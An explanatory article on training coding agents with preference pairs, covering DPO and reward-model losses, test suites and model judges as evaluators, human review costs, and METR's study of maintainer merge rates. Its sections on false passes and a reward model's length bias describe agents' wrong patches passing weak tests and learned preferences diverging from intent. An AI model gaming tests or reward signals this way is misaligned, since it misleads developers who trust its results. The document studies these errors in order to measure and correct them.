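# Preference pairs for coding agents: automated proposals, human review and rater agreement

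## Preference pairs, evaluators and reviewers in training coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands, edit code and run tests, and then submits a change. Developers can improve an agent by letting it attempt the same task more than once, marking one attempt as better than another, and training on thousands of these preference pairs. People do this slowly, so software now does much of the marking, using either a test suite or a second language model as the judge. The software sometimes marks the wrong attempt as better, so a team that trains on these pairs needs to know how often this happens and the smallest number of pairs people must check to find out.

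### Two patches for one bug

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, work through a small invented bug in which `parse_date("")` raises an error instead of returning `None`. The task's test checks that this call returns `None`, and two added lines fix the problem. One run of an agent might submit only those two lines, while another might also check the input's type, add a debugging message and rename a variable. Both patches pass the test, so its result gives no reason to prefer either, though a maintainer would probably rather merge the first.

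Each of those runs is an *attempt*. An attempt contains a *trajectory*, the record of the agent's actions and what its tools returned, and a *patch*, the code change the agent submits. In the example, the agent behind the larger patch explored the code, reproduced the error with a script, and added the type check and the message while looking for the cause. It then wrote the fix, renamed the variable and deleted the script. The patch doesn't include the deleted script, so someone who reads only the patch can't tell that the agent reproduced the bug before fixing it.

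A *preference pair* is two attempts at the same task plus a label that marks one as better. An *evaluator* is any automatic procedure that proposes the winner, such as a test suite, a *model judge* (a language model that compares or scores attempts) or both. A *reviewer* is a person who checks proposed pairs. "Better" can refer to the patch or to the trajectory, meaning the steps that led to it. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) presents a benchmark that pairs whole trajectories and labels them by criteria such as plan quality and how well the agent recovers from errors. The same two attempts can have different winners under different criteria, so a team needs a written labelling standard before it can call any label wrong.

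### How a pair trains a model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe two ways to turn pairs into training. The older one fits a *reward model*, which reads a task $x$ and an attempt $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links the scores to the labels:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

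Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each attempt a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives the leader an 88% chance.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the labelled winners become probable. Writing $y_w$ for the labelled winner and $y_l$ for the loser, it minimises the average of

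$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the model already puts the labelled winner two points ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it puts the labelled winner two points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and the push on the scores is roughly seven times as strong. The stronger push helps correct the model's mistakes, but it also means that a wrong label has the most effect when the model had the order right. Once trained, the reward model can pick the best of several attempts, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes an agent's high-scoring behaviour more likely.

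Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Reinforcement learning of this sort usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and that problem has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution so that the reward is written in terms of the trained model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the task. Both attempts in a pair share the task, so the extra term cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss of the same shape as before, with a score $s$ that comes from the agent's own probabilities:

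$$s(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to attempt $y$ on task $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the model before this training. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from that copy. For an agent, $y$ is a long record that includes text the tools returned. The tools behave the same whichever model calls them, so their part of the probability cancels in each score.

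At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with the largest steps on pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order from the label.

Neither loss, in this standard form, accounts for uncertainty about a label or for how much better one patch is than the other. Training would therefore treat the pair of small and large patches for `parse_date` the same way as a pair with one working patch and one broken one.

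### From human labels to automatic ones

People first supplied the labels for this kind of training by reading two answers and choosing one. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) tested labels from a language model instead. They gave the model a text and two candidate summaries, asked which was better, and used the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" as the label. Because the order of the candidates can sway a model, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. Human raters preferred the summariser trained on these labels to an untreated baseline 71% of the time, and preferred one trained on human labels to the same baseline 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated the cost at about $0.06 per AI label and $0.67 per human label, using a rough calculation from list prices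 that assumed about 300 words of reading per comparison and left out the cost of training annotators.

The price gap has widened since. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in a passage updated for 2026, puts one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and one AI preference at less than a cent. Its rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. The difference matters when checking labels, because noise averages out over many pairs and bias does not. Leading developers use AI feedback on their own models. For example, when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude itself produces rankings of possible responses, which can help train later versions.

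Code, unlike summaries, can also be labelled by running it. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes selecting successful agent trajectories with executable checks as common practice. *CodeScaler* (2026) sampled eight solutions to each programming problem and paired solutions that passed every test with solutions that failed at least one, producing 52,574 pairs for a reward model. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025, since updated to May 2026) covers 39 representative models released from February 2025 onwards. Of these, 24 used reinforcement learning, often with test results as the reward.

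Some work still uses human labels and model judges. *RightDiff* (2026) trains on a mixture that includes pairs from human annotators and pairs made by inserting bugs into working programs. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), a model judge compares two continuations of the same agent run under shuffled labels and answers A, B or tie, though a plain preference pair cannot record a tie.

### Why passing tests does not settle a preference

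*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test suite's pass-or-fail result cannot separate two successful attempts, or two unsuccessful ones. As agents improve, more of the attempts at a given task pass, so more pairs consist of two passing attempts, like the two patches for `parse_date`.

Tests can miss differences that matter. Goel and colleagues examined 6,728 passing patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks from real projects. They removed one block of changed code at a time and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in a patch could be removed this way without failing a test. But when a model wrote extra calls to probe those blocks, 89% of the blocks were found to change what the program did. They also cite a study of agents from 2024 and 2025 in which maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the test-passing patches.

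A person or a model has to look at what the extra code does before breaking the tie, because automatically preferring the smaller patch would sometimes reject useful code. For about 36% of the probed blocks, the developer's fix behaved like the agent's full patch, so the extra code did something the developer also wanted but the tests never checked. For about 45%, the developer's fix behaved like the patch with the block removed, which suggests that nobody had asked for the change. Developers' patches also contain blocks that the tests do not need, about 14% on average.

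Tests can also reject valid solutions. In a 2026 discussion of coding benchmarks, OpenAI noted that this may happen with tests taken from a pull request (a proposed change to a project), because those tests were written to check one particular change.

### What it costs a person to look

Reading an agent's work takes far longer than reading two summaries. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 trajectories with more than 63,000 steps, around 35 each. It judged fully manual annotation prohibitively expensive, so a model drafted the annotations and two people checked them against the complete trajectory. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) averaged about 30 minutes per trajectory on a coding benchmark, even though their screen already showed the errors a model judge had flagged. The work also requires skilled people. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) chose four annotators with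 expertise in software engineering and log debugging. Its 148 annotated agent runs contain 841 errors, between five and six per run.

If a dataset has 10,000 pairs and a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each attempt (both figures are illustrative), a pair takes an hour and the dataset takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. The real figure could well be lower, because the annotators in those studies were locating individual errors, which is slower than choosing a winner, and because a reviewer can skim the trajectories when the patches make the answer clear. But even at 20 minutes per pair, the review would take more than 3,000 hours. Most teams cannot have people review every pair in a dataset this large, so they have to choose which part of the data people should read.

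### Right, agreed and useful

Reports on preference data often run together whether a label is right, whether two raters agree on it, and whether training on it helps.

Whether a label is correct depends on the written labelling standard. If the standard ranks unrequested changes below a clean fix, the two-line patch is better, and a label preferring the larger patch is wrong no matter how many raters chose it. If the standard mentions only the tests, it gives no basis for preferring either patch, so either label is arbitrary.

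Rater agreement measures consistency and is only indirect evidence that labels are correct. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science read failed agent runs and named the step that caused the failure. When two students read the same run, they named the same step only 40% of the time. If each run has one root step, at least one of the two was wrong in the other 60%. Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, the two annotators agreed closely on the labels, but both had started from the same model's draft, which may explain some of their agreement. The tasks differ too much to compare this result directly with that of *LongRCA Bench*. Still, if a team shows reviewers the evaluator's choice before they make their own, its agreement figures may be inflated in the same way.

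*Usefulness* can be judged only after training. Lee and colleagues compared a simpler and a more detailed prompt for their AI labeller. Labels from the detailed prompt agreed with human choices slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on them matched held-out human preferences less often (74.2% against 77.9%). People preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt's training run 59% of the time. In this single comparison, label quality predicted the better result and reward model accuracy did not, but Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

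Shum and colleagues compared two reward models for coding agents that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When each was used as the reward in reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The model that made training collapse had two faults that the selection test had not revealed: it was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones across the whole range, and its scores were a poorer guide to the chance that an attempt was correct.

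A pipeline that keeps these questions apart measures them at different steps:

1. Run the agent several times on each task and store the attempts.
2. Choose two attempts at the same task, and let the evaluator propose a winner.
3. Draw some pairs at random for review, to estimate how many labels are wrong.
4. Send reviewers further pairs that look likely to be wrong.
5. Have reviewers apply the written standard and overturn wrong winners.
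6. Measure how far reviewers agree with one another and with the evaluator.
7. Correct the labels, and use the overturned ones to improve the evaluator.
8. Train the reward model or the agent, and test the resulting agent on new tasks.

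## Choosing which attempts to compare and proposing a winner

A team writes its labelling standard first, and only then chooses which attempts to pair.

### Writing the labelling standard

For bug fixes and small features, four criteria in a fixed order cover most cases:

1. **Correctness:** the patch does what the issue asks, including in cases the tests leave out.
2. **Damage to other code:** the patch doesn't break behaviour that worked before or open a security hole.
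3. **Scope:** the patch leaves out changes that nobody asked for.
4. **Maintainability:** another developer could read the change and build on it.

A reviewer compares the attempts on correctness first and moves to the next criterion on the list only if they tie. The fixed order matters because with a weighted total, a tidy patch that doesn't work could beat an untidy one that does. The two `parse_date` patches tie on correctness. If the larger one breaks nothing else, they also tie on damage, and the two-line patch wins on scope.

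Two failing patches need a separate rule. They tie on correctness, so the list would next compare them on how much damage they did and how much they changed. An attempt that submitted nothing could then beat one that was a single line away from a fix. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares failed attempts by how much progress they made. Its judge considers whether the agent got closer to the relevant code, gathered useful evidence, edited in a sensible direction and failed in a way it could recover from.

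Naming the criterion that matters for a given comparison also seems to help. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained reward models on pairs of code snippets that differ in correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Their 8-billion-parameter model picked the better snippet 89.8% of the time when its prompt named the relevant criterion, and 88.2% when the prompt listed all of them. The difference is small and comes from a reward model rather than from people, but naming the criterion takes almost no effort.

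Reviewers should be able to check the criteria they are given. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked developers to compare code snippets for which tests or analysis tools had already settled the answer. Three developers looked at each pair, each spending 7.8 minutes on average, and their majority vote failed to settle 15% to 40% of the pairs, depending on the criterion. The developers tended to beat models on correctness but did less well on qualities such as speed and security. If speed matters to a team, measuring it is probably better than asking a reviewer to estimate it.

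Finally, the standard needs rules for discarding pairs. If two attempts are level on all four criteria, the pair is a tie, and picking a winner would train the model on an arbitrary preference. Pairs are also worth discarding when the issue is too vague to define a correct fix, when the test environment broke during a run, or when the patches differ only in formatting.

Filtering can remove many pairs. For one part of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 309 tasks from one model and kept the two that differed most. Developers could skip ties, and the benchmark kept only pairs without conflicting votes, which left 145 of the 309. A team should count its discards, because throwing out the hard pairs makes the evaluator look more reliable than it is.

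### Eight attempts at one issue

The rest of the argument is easier to follow with a running example, in which every number is illustrative. A team collects 1,000 issues and runs its agent 8 times on each, which gives 8,000 attempts. Eight attempts at one issue can form 28 different pairs. Suppose that on one issue 3 attempts pass the tests and 5 fail:

- Each of the 3 passes can face each of the 5 failures, which makes 15 pass-fail pairs.
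- The passes form 3 pairs among themselves and the failures form 10, which makes 13 same-outcome pairs.

The team keeps 10 of the 28 pairs on each issue, so the whole dataset has 10,000 pairs.

If $k$ of an issue's 8 attempts pass, the issue has $k(8-k)$ pass-fail pairs. That is 16 when half the attempts pass, 7 when only one passes or only one fails, and none when all pass or all fail. A team that uses only pass-fail pairs therefore gets no pairs from its easiest and hardest issues, and it can't reach 10 on an issue with a single pass or failure.

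Pairs from the same issue share attempts, so wrong labels tend to come in clusters. If one of the 3 passing attempts passed only because the tests were weak, 5 of the 15 pass-fail labels are no longer justified. The cap of 10 pairs per issue limits the harm from one bad attempt or test suite.

### A passing attempt against a failing one

Pass-fail pairs take the least work to label, because the tests have already run and nobody has to judge the attempts, but the labels are only as good as the tests. *CodeScaler* took the problems for its 52,574 pass-fail pairs from DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 programming problems. Each problem has at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them.

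To see how much this mattered, its developers built a second reward model from KodCode, where a language model wrote the tests. They used each reward model to train the same language model, which solved 16.0% of a sample of problems from the contest site Codeforces with the DeepCoder pairs and 11.6% with the KodCode pairs. The gaps on two other benchmarks were smaller. The datasets differ in their problems as well as their tests, so test quality may not explain the whole difference.

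A team must also decide what counts as a pass. *CodeScaler* compared its rule that a solution must pass every test with a looser one that accepted any solution passing more than 70% of them. After reinforcement learning, the strict rule led to a slightly higher average (38.6% of problems solved against 37.9%). But the looser rule did better on two of the four benchmarks, and its lower average comes mostly from one set of simple Python problems. The better argument for the strict rule is that a solution that fails a valid test is wrong, so it makes little sense to label it as the example to follow.

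The developers also added about 30% more pairs in which the loser was code written for a different problem. They wanted to stop a model from earning a high score with good code that ignores the question. On test data that included such mismatches, the chance that the reward model scored a good solution above a bad one rose from 91% to 99%. Raising the share of mismatched pairs to 50% did not improve this further.

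All of these pairs compare short, self-contained programs. A coding agent's patch changes a large existing project, where the tests usually cover less of what could go wrong.

### Two attempts with the same test result

When both attempts pass or both fail, a model judge has to propose the winner. Wu and colleagues built their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, around such pairs because reinforcement learning can waste these attempts. Their training runs eight attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others. If all eight fail, every reward is zero and so is every difference, so the agent learns nothing from them.

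The method first sorts the attempts at a task into passes and failures and compares them only within each group. It then shortens every trajectory so that two fit into one prompt. It removes the agent's private reasoning, keeps the exact actions, and cuts or summarises long outputs while preserving error messages. It also adds a few counts, such as how many commands the agent ran after its last edit and how often it repeated itself.

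The judge is the same model being trained. It reads the issue, two shortened trajectories in random order and the reference patch (the known correct fix). For failed attempts, it applies the progress questions described above. For passing attempts, it checks whether the agent investigated the right code, used evidence, made targeted edits, fixed the root cause and avoided likely regressions. It must name a winner and rate the strength of its preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong).

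Groups of up to four attempts get every possible comparison. Larger groups get a schedule that pairs attempts with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament. The five failures in the running example would need 8 of their 10 possible comparisons, and eight failures would need 20 of 28.

A Bradley-Terry fit turns the verdicts into one score $s_i$ per attempt by minimising

$$-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\alpha\,\log\sigma(s_{\text{winner}}-s_{\text{loser}})+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

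Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the verdict, and a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, stops the score of an attempt that won every comparison from growing without limit.

The scores then become small rewards. The method rescales them within the group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and sets anything within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero. This does roughly the job of a tie rule, since the judge itself isn't allowed to call a tie. A smooth curve flattens the extremes, and after centring and rescaling each attempt has a value $q_i$ between −1 and 1. The final reward is

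$$R_i=\begin{cases}1+a_1q_i & \text{if the attempt passes}\\ a_0q_i & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } a_0+a_1<1$$

The lowest possible reward for a pass is $1-a_1$, and the highest for a failure is $a_0$. The condition on the right ensures that $1-a_1 > a_0$, so no judge score can give a failure a higher reward than a pass.

In the main experiments $a_0$ was 0.15 and $a_1$ was 0, so the judge ranked only failures. Suppose the five failures in the running example have rescaled scores of 1.4, 0.5, −0.1, −0.6 and −1.2. Their rewards are then about 0.15, 0, 0, −0.02 and −0.13, while each of the three passes gets 1. The best failure's reward is still below the average of the other attempts, so training still discourages it, but with an advantage of −0.26 instead of −0.43. If all eight attempts had failed, a top-ranked failure with the full 0.15 would have had an advantage of about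 0.17, compared with zero without the ranking.

This improved results on SWE-bench Verified. After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the tasks, compared with 32.1% for the same model trained on test results alone. On SWE-bench-Live Lite, a set of 300 tasks, its score rose from 6.3% to 8.1%. A 32-billion-parameter model gained only 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, about as much as scores varied between evaluation runs. The reported variation was measured by repeating the evaluation, not the training, so it's hard to say how much of any single gain would survive a second training run. Still, results improved in every setting Wu and colleagues tried.

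Judging added about 20% to training time. Training longer on test results alone doesn't seem to replace the judge, because the 14-billion-parameter model did better after 270 steps with the judge (33.2%) than after 400 steps without it.

To check whether any small variation in the rewards would have helped, Wu and colleagues replaced the judge's rewards with random ones of the same size. The model then solved 30.9% of tasks, compared with 31.0% using test results alone and 33.2% using the judge's rewards, so the judge's rankings contain useful information.

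The source of that information is less clear. The judge sees the reference patch, and none of the ablations removes it, so part of the gain may come from knowing the answer rather than from skill at judging debugging. A team whose issues have no known fix may not get the same result.

No person checked the verdicts either. They were compared only with those of another model, Kimi K2.5, on 200 comparisons every 10 training steps. Agreement, measured by an F1 score that gives both answers equal weight, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Judgments this noisy can apparently still help as small adjustments to a reward, but that doesn't make them good enough to store as 10,000 preference labels, because training would then ignore how doubtful each one was.

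### Pairs from commits, repairs and inserted bugs

Pairs can also come from commits (saved changes to a project) instead of an agent's own attempts. When a project accepts a developer's change to a file, the new version is usually better than the old one in some respect. Paul and colleagues relied on this to build the largest part of their dataset, 126,586 pairs of code before and after a commit.

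They searched public GitHub projects for commits that changed a single file, and trained small classifiers to find those aimed at one of their five criteria. They kept only commits that were part of a merged pull request and that nobody had later reverted. Several language models then read both versions and rated the change from 1 to 5. A 5 required a large improvement on the criterion, few unrelated edits and no new bugs, while a 1 meant the change made no improvement or did harm. They discarded changes on which the models disagreed, as well as those with several purposes or no clear one. Finally, a model wrote a task description that could plausibly have led to either version.

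These pairs are useful because a maintainer accepted the winner and because they cover qualities that most tests don't measure. But the agent wrote neither version, there is no trajectory, and the task description was written after both versions. The pairs are therefore better suited to training a reward model than to DPO, which would adjust the probability of code that the agent might never write.

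Another way to get a pair is to break working code. Paul and colleagues made 54,969 pairs by asking a model to add bugs to existing solutions while keeping the structure similar and leaving no hints in names or comments. The label is right as long as the inserted bug is real. It is unclear whether artificial bugs resemble the mistakes agents make.

Most of the rest of the dataset, which has more than 350,000 pairs in total, comes from existing collections, including security fixes and contest solutions where the winner is at least five times as efficient as the loser. It also includes 2,896 difficult pairs from *CodeScaler*, in which the losing solution passes most but not all of the tests.

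These methods came from older projects such as CodeFavor, a 2024 framework by Liu and colleagues. In CodeFavor, a model with 70 billion parameters turned 22,469 Python commits into 20,641 pairs and discarded the rest as insignificant. The same model also reviewed code that a weaker model had drafted for 50,661 instructions. It judged 82% of the drafts worth revising, and the project paired each of these with its revision and labeled the revision as better. None of these steps runs the code, so the labels depend entirely on the larger model's judgment. The project also removed comments from these pairs, since a fluent comment can make faulty code look right.

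CodeUltraFeedback (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) relied on an LLM judge throughout. It collected four answers to each of 10,000 coding instructions from a pool of 14 models, and GPT-3.5 rated them on five coding preferences. Training a small model on this data with DPO raised its ratings by 23% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and by 30% with GPT-4. The first figure may be inflated because GPT-3.5 also produced the training labels. More convincingly, the model's success rate on a test-based benchmark also rose, by about 10% in relative terms.

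### How the choice of pairs changes what the agent learns

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Paul and colleagues trained separate versions of the same 8-billion-parameter reward model, each on pairs for a single criterion. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each version picked the better snippet (guessing would give 50%).

| Training pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
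|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five criteria | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Correctness only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Speed only | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory use only | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Security only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |

A reward model trained only on correctness is nearly as good at judging correctness as the full model, but not much better than guessing on readability. If the team in the running example kept only pass-fail pairs, it should expect a similar result. The agent would learn to pass tests, but nothing in the data would directly teach it to prefer the two-line `parse_date` patch to the larger one. Same-outcome pairs can teach that preference, but their labels are less certain.

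Adding more same-outcome pairs doesn't always help, however. After 270 steps, Wu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model solved 32.0% of tasks when they ranked only the passing attempts, 33.2% when they ranked only the failing ones, and 33.1% when they ranked both. They measured success by tests, so the experiment can't show whether ranking the passing attempts made the patches cleaner, which would be the main reason to rank them.

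A reward model can also learn unintended preferences from pairs. The wrong solutions that the *CodeScaler* reward model scored highest were on average 28% longer than the correct solutions it scored highest. Correct solutions that it ranked last tended to be short. Its training labels depended only on tests, so the preference for length may have come from a pattern in the pairs or from Skywork-Reward-V2, the general reward model it started from. A team can check its own pairs for such a pattern before training by comparing the average length of winners and losers.

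DPO adds a further complication because its loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A model produces answers A, B and C with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the only training pair prefers A to B. DPO can bring its loss to zero by changing these probabilities to 20%, 0% and 80%. A has become less likely even though it won, and most of the probability is now on C, which is not in the training pair.

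This is harmless if C is better than A, but harmful if C is wrong. Yin and colleagues therefore expected DPO to add little where tests can identify a correct answer, but to help with qualities like efficiency, where a better solution than the labelled winner may exist. Their experiments on six kinds of code preference supported this. Plain imitation of the winners was more stable for correctness, while imitation followed by DPO worked best for efficiency and conciseness. It is uncertain whether this carries over to long agent runs, since the experiments used single programs.

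This is a reason to spread the running example's 10 pairs over all 8 attempts. Ten pairs have 20 places, so each attempt can appear two or three times, and every attempt that the agent is already inclined to make gets compared. On the issue with 3 passes and 5 failures, the team might keep 6 pass-fail pairs and 4 same-outcome pairs (also illustrative numbers). It should store each pair's type next to the label, since a test suite and a model judge make different mistakes.

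## How tests and model judges pick the wrong winner

A test suite usually picks the wrong winner because it checks too little of the behavior requested in the issue, or because it requires details of the official fix that aren't in the issue. A model judge's verdict can change with the order of the attempts, a misleading comment or chance, and model judges weigh some qualities differently from developers. Automatic checks catch many of these errors cheaply, so a team should run them before paying anyone to read code.

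### Wrong patches that pass the tests

A *false pass* is a wrong patch that passes the tests. It happens when the tests don't check part of the required behaviour. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for tests written by coding agents, calls this fault weak specification.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for code that the existing suites never reached. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests that catch them. This strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. Of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, 19.78% now failed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier counts, both lower. In one, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. In the other, 12.75% of a single agent's 251 patches were wrong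 but passed.

A quick way to find weak tests is to run them on code that can't be right. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, using CoderEval, a set of 460 function-writing problems in Java and Python. An empty function passed the tests for 9 of the Java problems. A function that only returned a default value, such as `null` or 0, passed for another 17 Java problems and one Python problem. For a bug fix, the equivalent is to run the issue's tests on the unpatched project, where at least one should fail. A stricter check is to break the official fix in small ways, such as removing a condition, and count how many broken versions still pass.

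The script that reads the test output can also have bugs. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that their script read each test's result line but missed failures that the Django web framework reports only in a summary at the end. As a result, they wrongly dropped three patches from their sample. A team can catch such bugs by comparing the script's results with the raw logs for a few dozen runs.

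### Correct patches that fail the tests

A *false failure* is a correct patch that fails the tests. Tests written for one fix can cause this, for example by requiring a helper function's name or an exact error message that the issue never mentions. *SWEPatchTest* calls this solution bias. A test suite can have both faults.

Running the official fix against its own tests finds the most obvious cases. Crupi and colleagues found that the reference solution failed for 20 of the 230 Java problems in CoderEval and 39 of the 230 Python problems. Repeating the run a few times also exposes tests whose results change at random. But the official fix will pass any test written to fit it, no matter how strict, so a team should also look at attempts that fail only one or two tests and compare those tests with the text of the issue. A model can do the first round of sorting.

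Stronger tests can add false failures. Shen and colleagues took 90 Django patches with labels based on the SWE-ABS tests, checked every label and changed 11. Eight patches labelled as incorrect were correct. Seven of them had failed on a detail the issue didn't specify, and one had failed a broken test. The other three patches were labelled as correct but mishandled an input that no test covered.

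That left 55 wrong patches. A model then compared each failing test with its issue and found that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 patches and did not require it for 32. The answer was unclear for 14, and the other 3 had no failing test to compare. No person has checked these classifications, and the sample comes from one project, but the results suggest that the true share of false passes could be well below the 20% that the stronger tests reject.

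### What a wrong test result does to a pair

A wrong test result doesn't always produce a wrong label. In a pass-fail pair, the evaluator prefers the attempt that passed. Each of the two results can be true or false, which gives four possibilities. The shares below assume that 20% of passes and 4% of failures are false and that the two errors are independent. All of these numbers are illustrative.

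| Attempt that passed | Attempt that failed | Label under the written standard | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Right | 76.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Depends on which made more progress | 19.2% |
| Correct | Correct | Depends on damage, scope and maintainability | 3.2% |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | 0.8% |

Suppose every issue in the running example contributes 6 pass-fail pairs, for a total of 6,000. If the labels in the two middle rows are right half the time, about 720 of the 6,000 labels (12%) are wrong. The true share is probably lower, because a wrong patch that passes the tests is often closer to a correct fix than one that fails them.

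### What maintainers thought of passing patches

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would decline roughly half of the passing patches. In its March 2026 study, four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Five models had written the patches, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told who or what had written each patch. They accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

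To see how consistent such decisions are, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. On average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it.

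The maintainers could reject a patch for not fixing the issue or having bugs, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, such as being verbose or not following the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do what the issue asked. More of Claude Opus 4's rejected patches had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

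False failures were rarer. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where it had rejected a valid patch. METR didn't choose these patches at random, so the figure is rough.

METR says the gap doesn't show that agents can't write mergeable code, because the agents had one attempt each, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after feedback. It adds that better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The study covers one benchmark, one agent set-up and models that are now old. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the merged patches. Merge rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

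The 24-point gap is not a label error rate, because the standard in the running example puts correctness before quality. A quality complaint about the passing attempt therefore never overturns a pass-fail label. Such complaints matter for pairs in which both attempts pass. A team can find some of these quality problems without reviewers by running the project's full test suite and style checker on every passing patch.

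### Model judges on code with a known answer

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 26 model judges on 4,260 pairs, a number they raised to 5,352 a month later. The pairs come from programming contest problems and cover three tasks: writing a solution, repairing a faulty one and writing a test case. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is wrong, according to the contest's tests or known outputs. The judges couldn't run the code. They saw each pair in both orders, and their scores are averaged over the two, so guessing gives 50%.

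The table shows four of the judges, with the percentage of verdicts that were correct in the larger version.

| Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |

The first three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did worse than Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Models trained specifically to judge had no clear advantage.

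Jiang and colleagues found that some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, tended to favour the second answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Scoring each answer on its own, on a scale of 1 to 5, avoids order effects, but the judges then gave both answers the same score about half the time.

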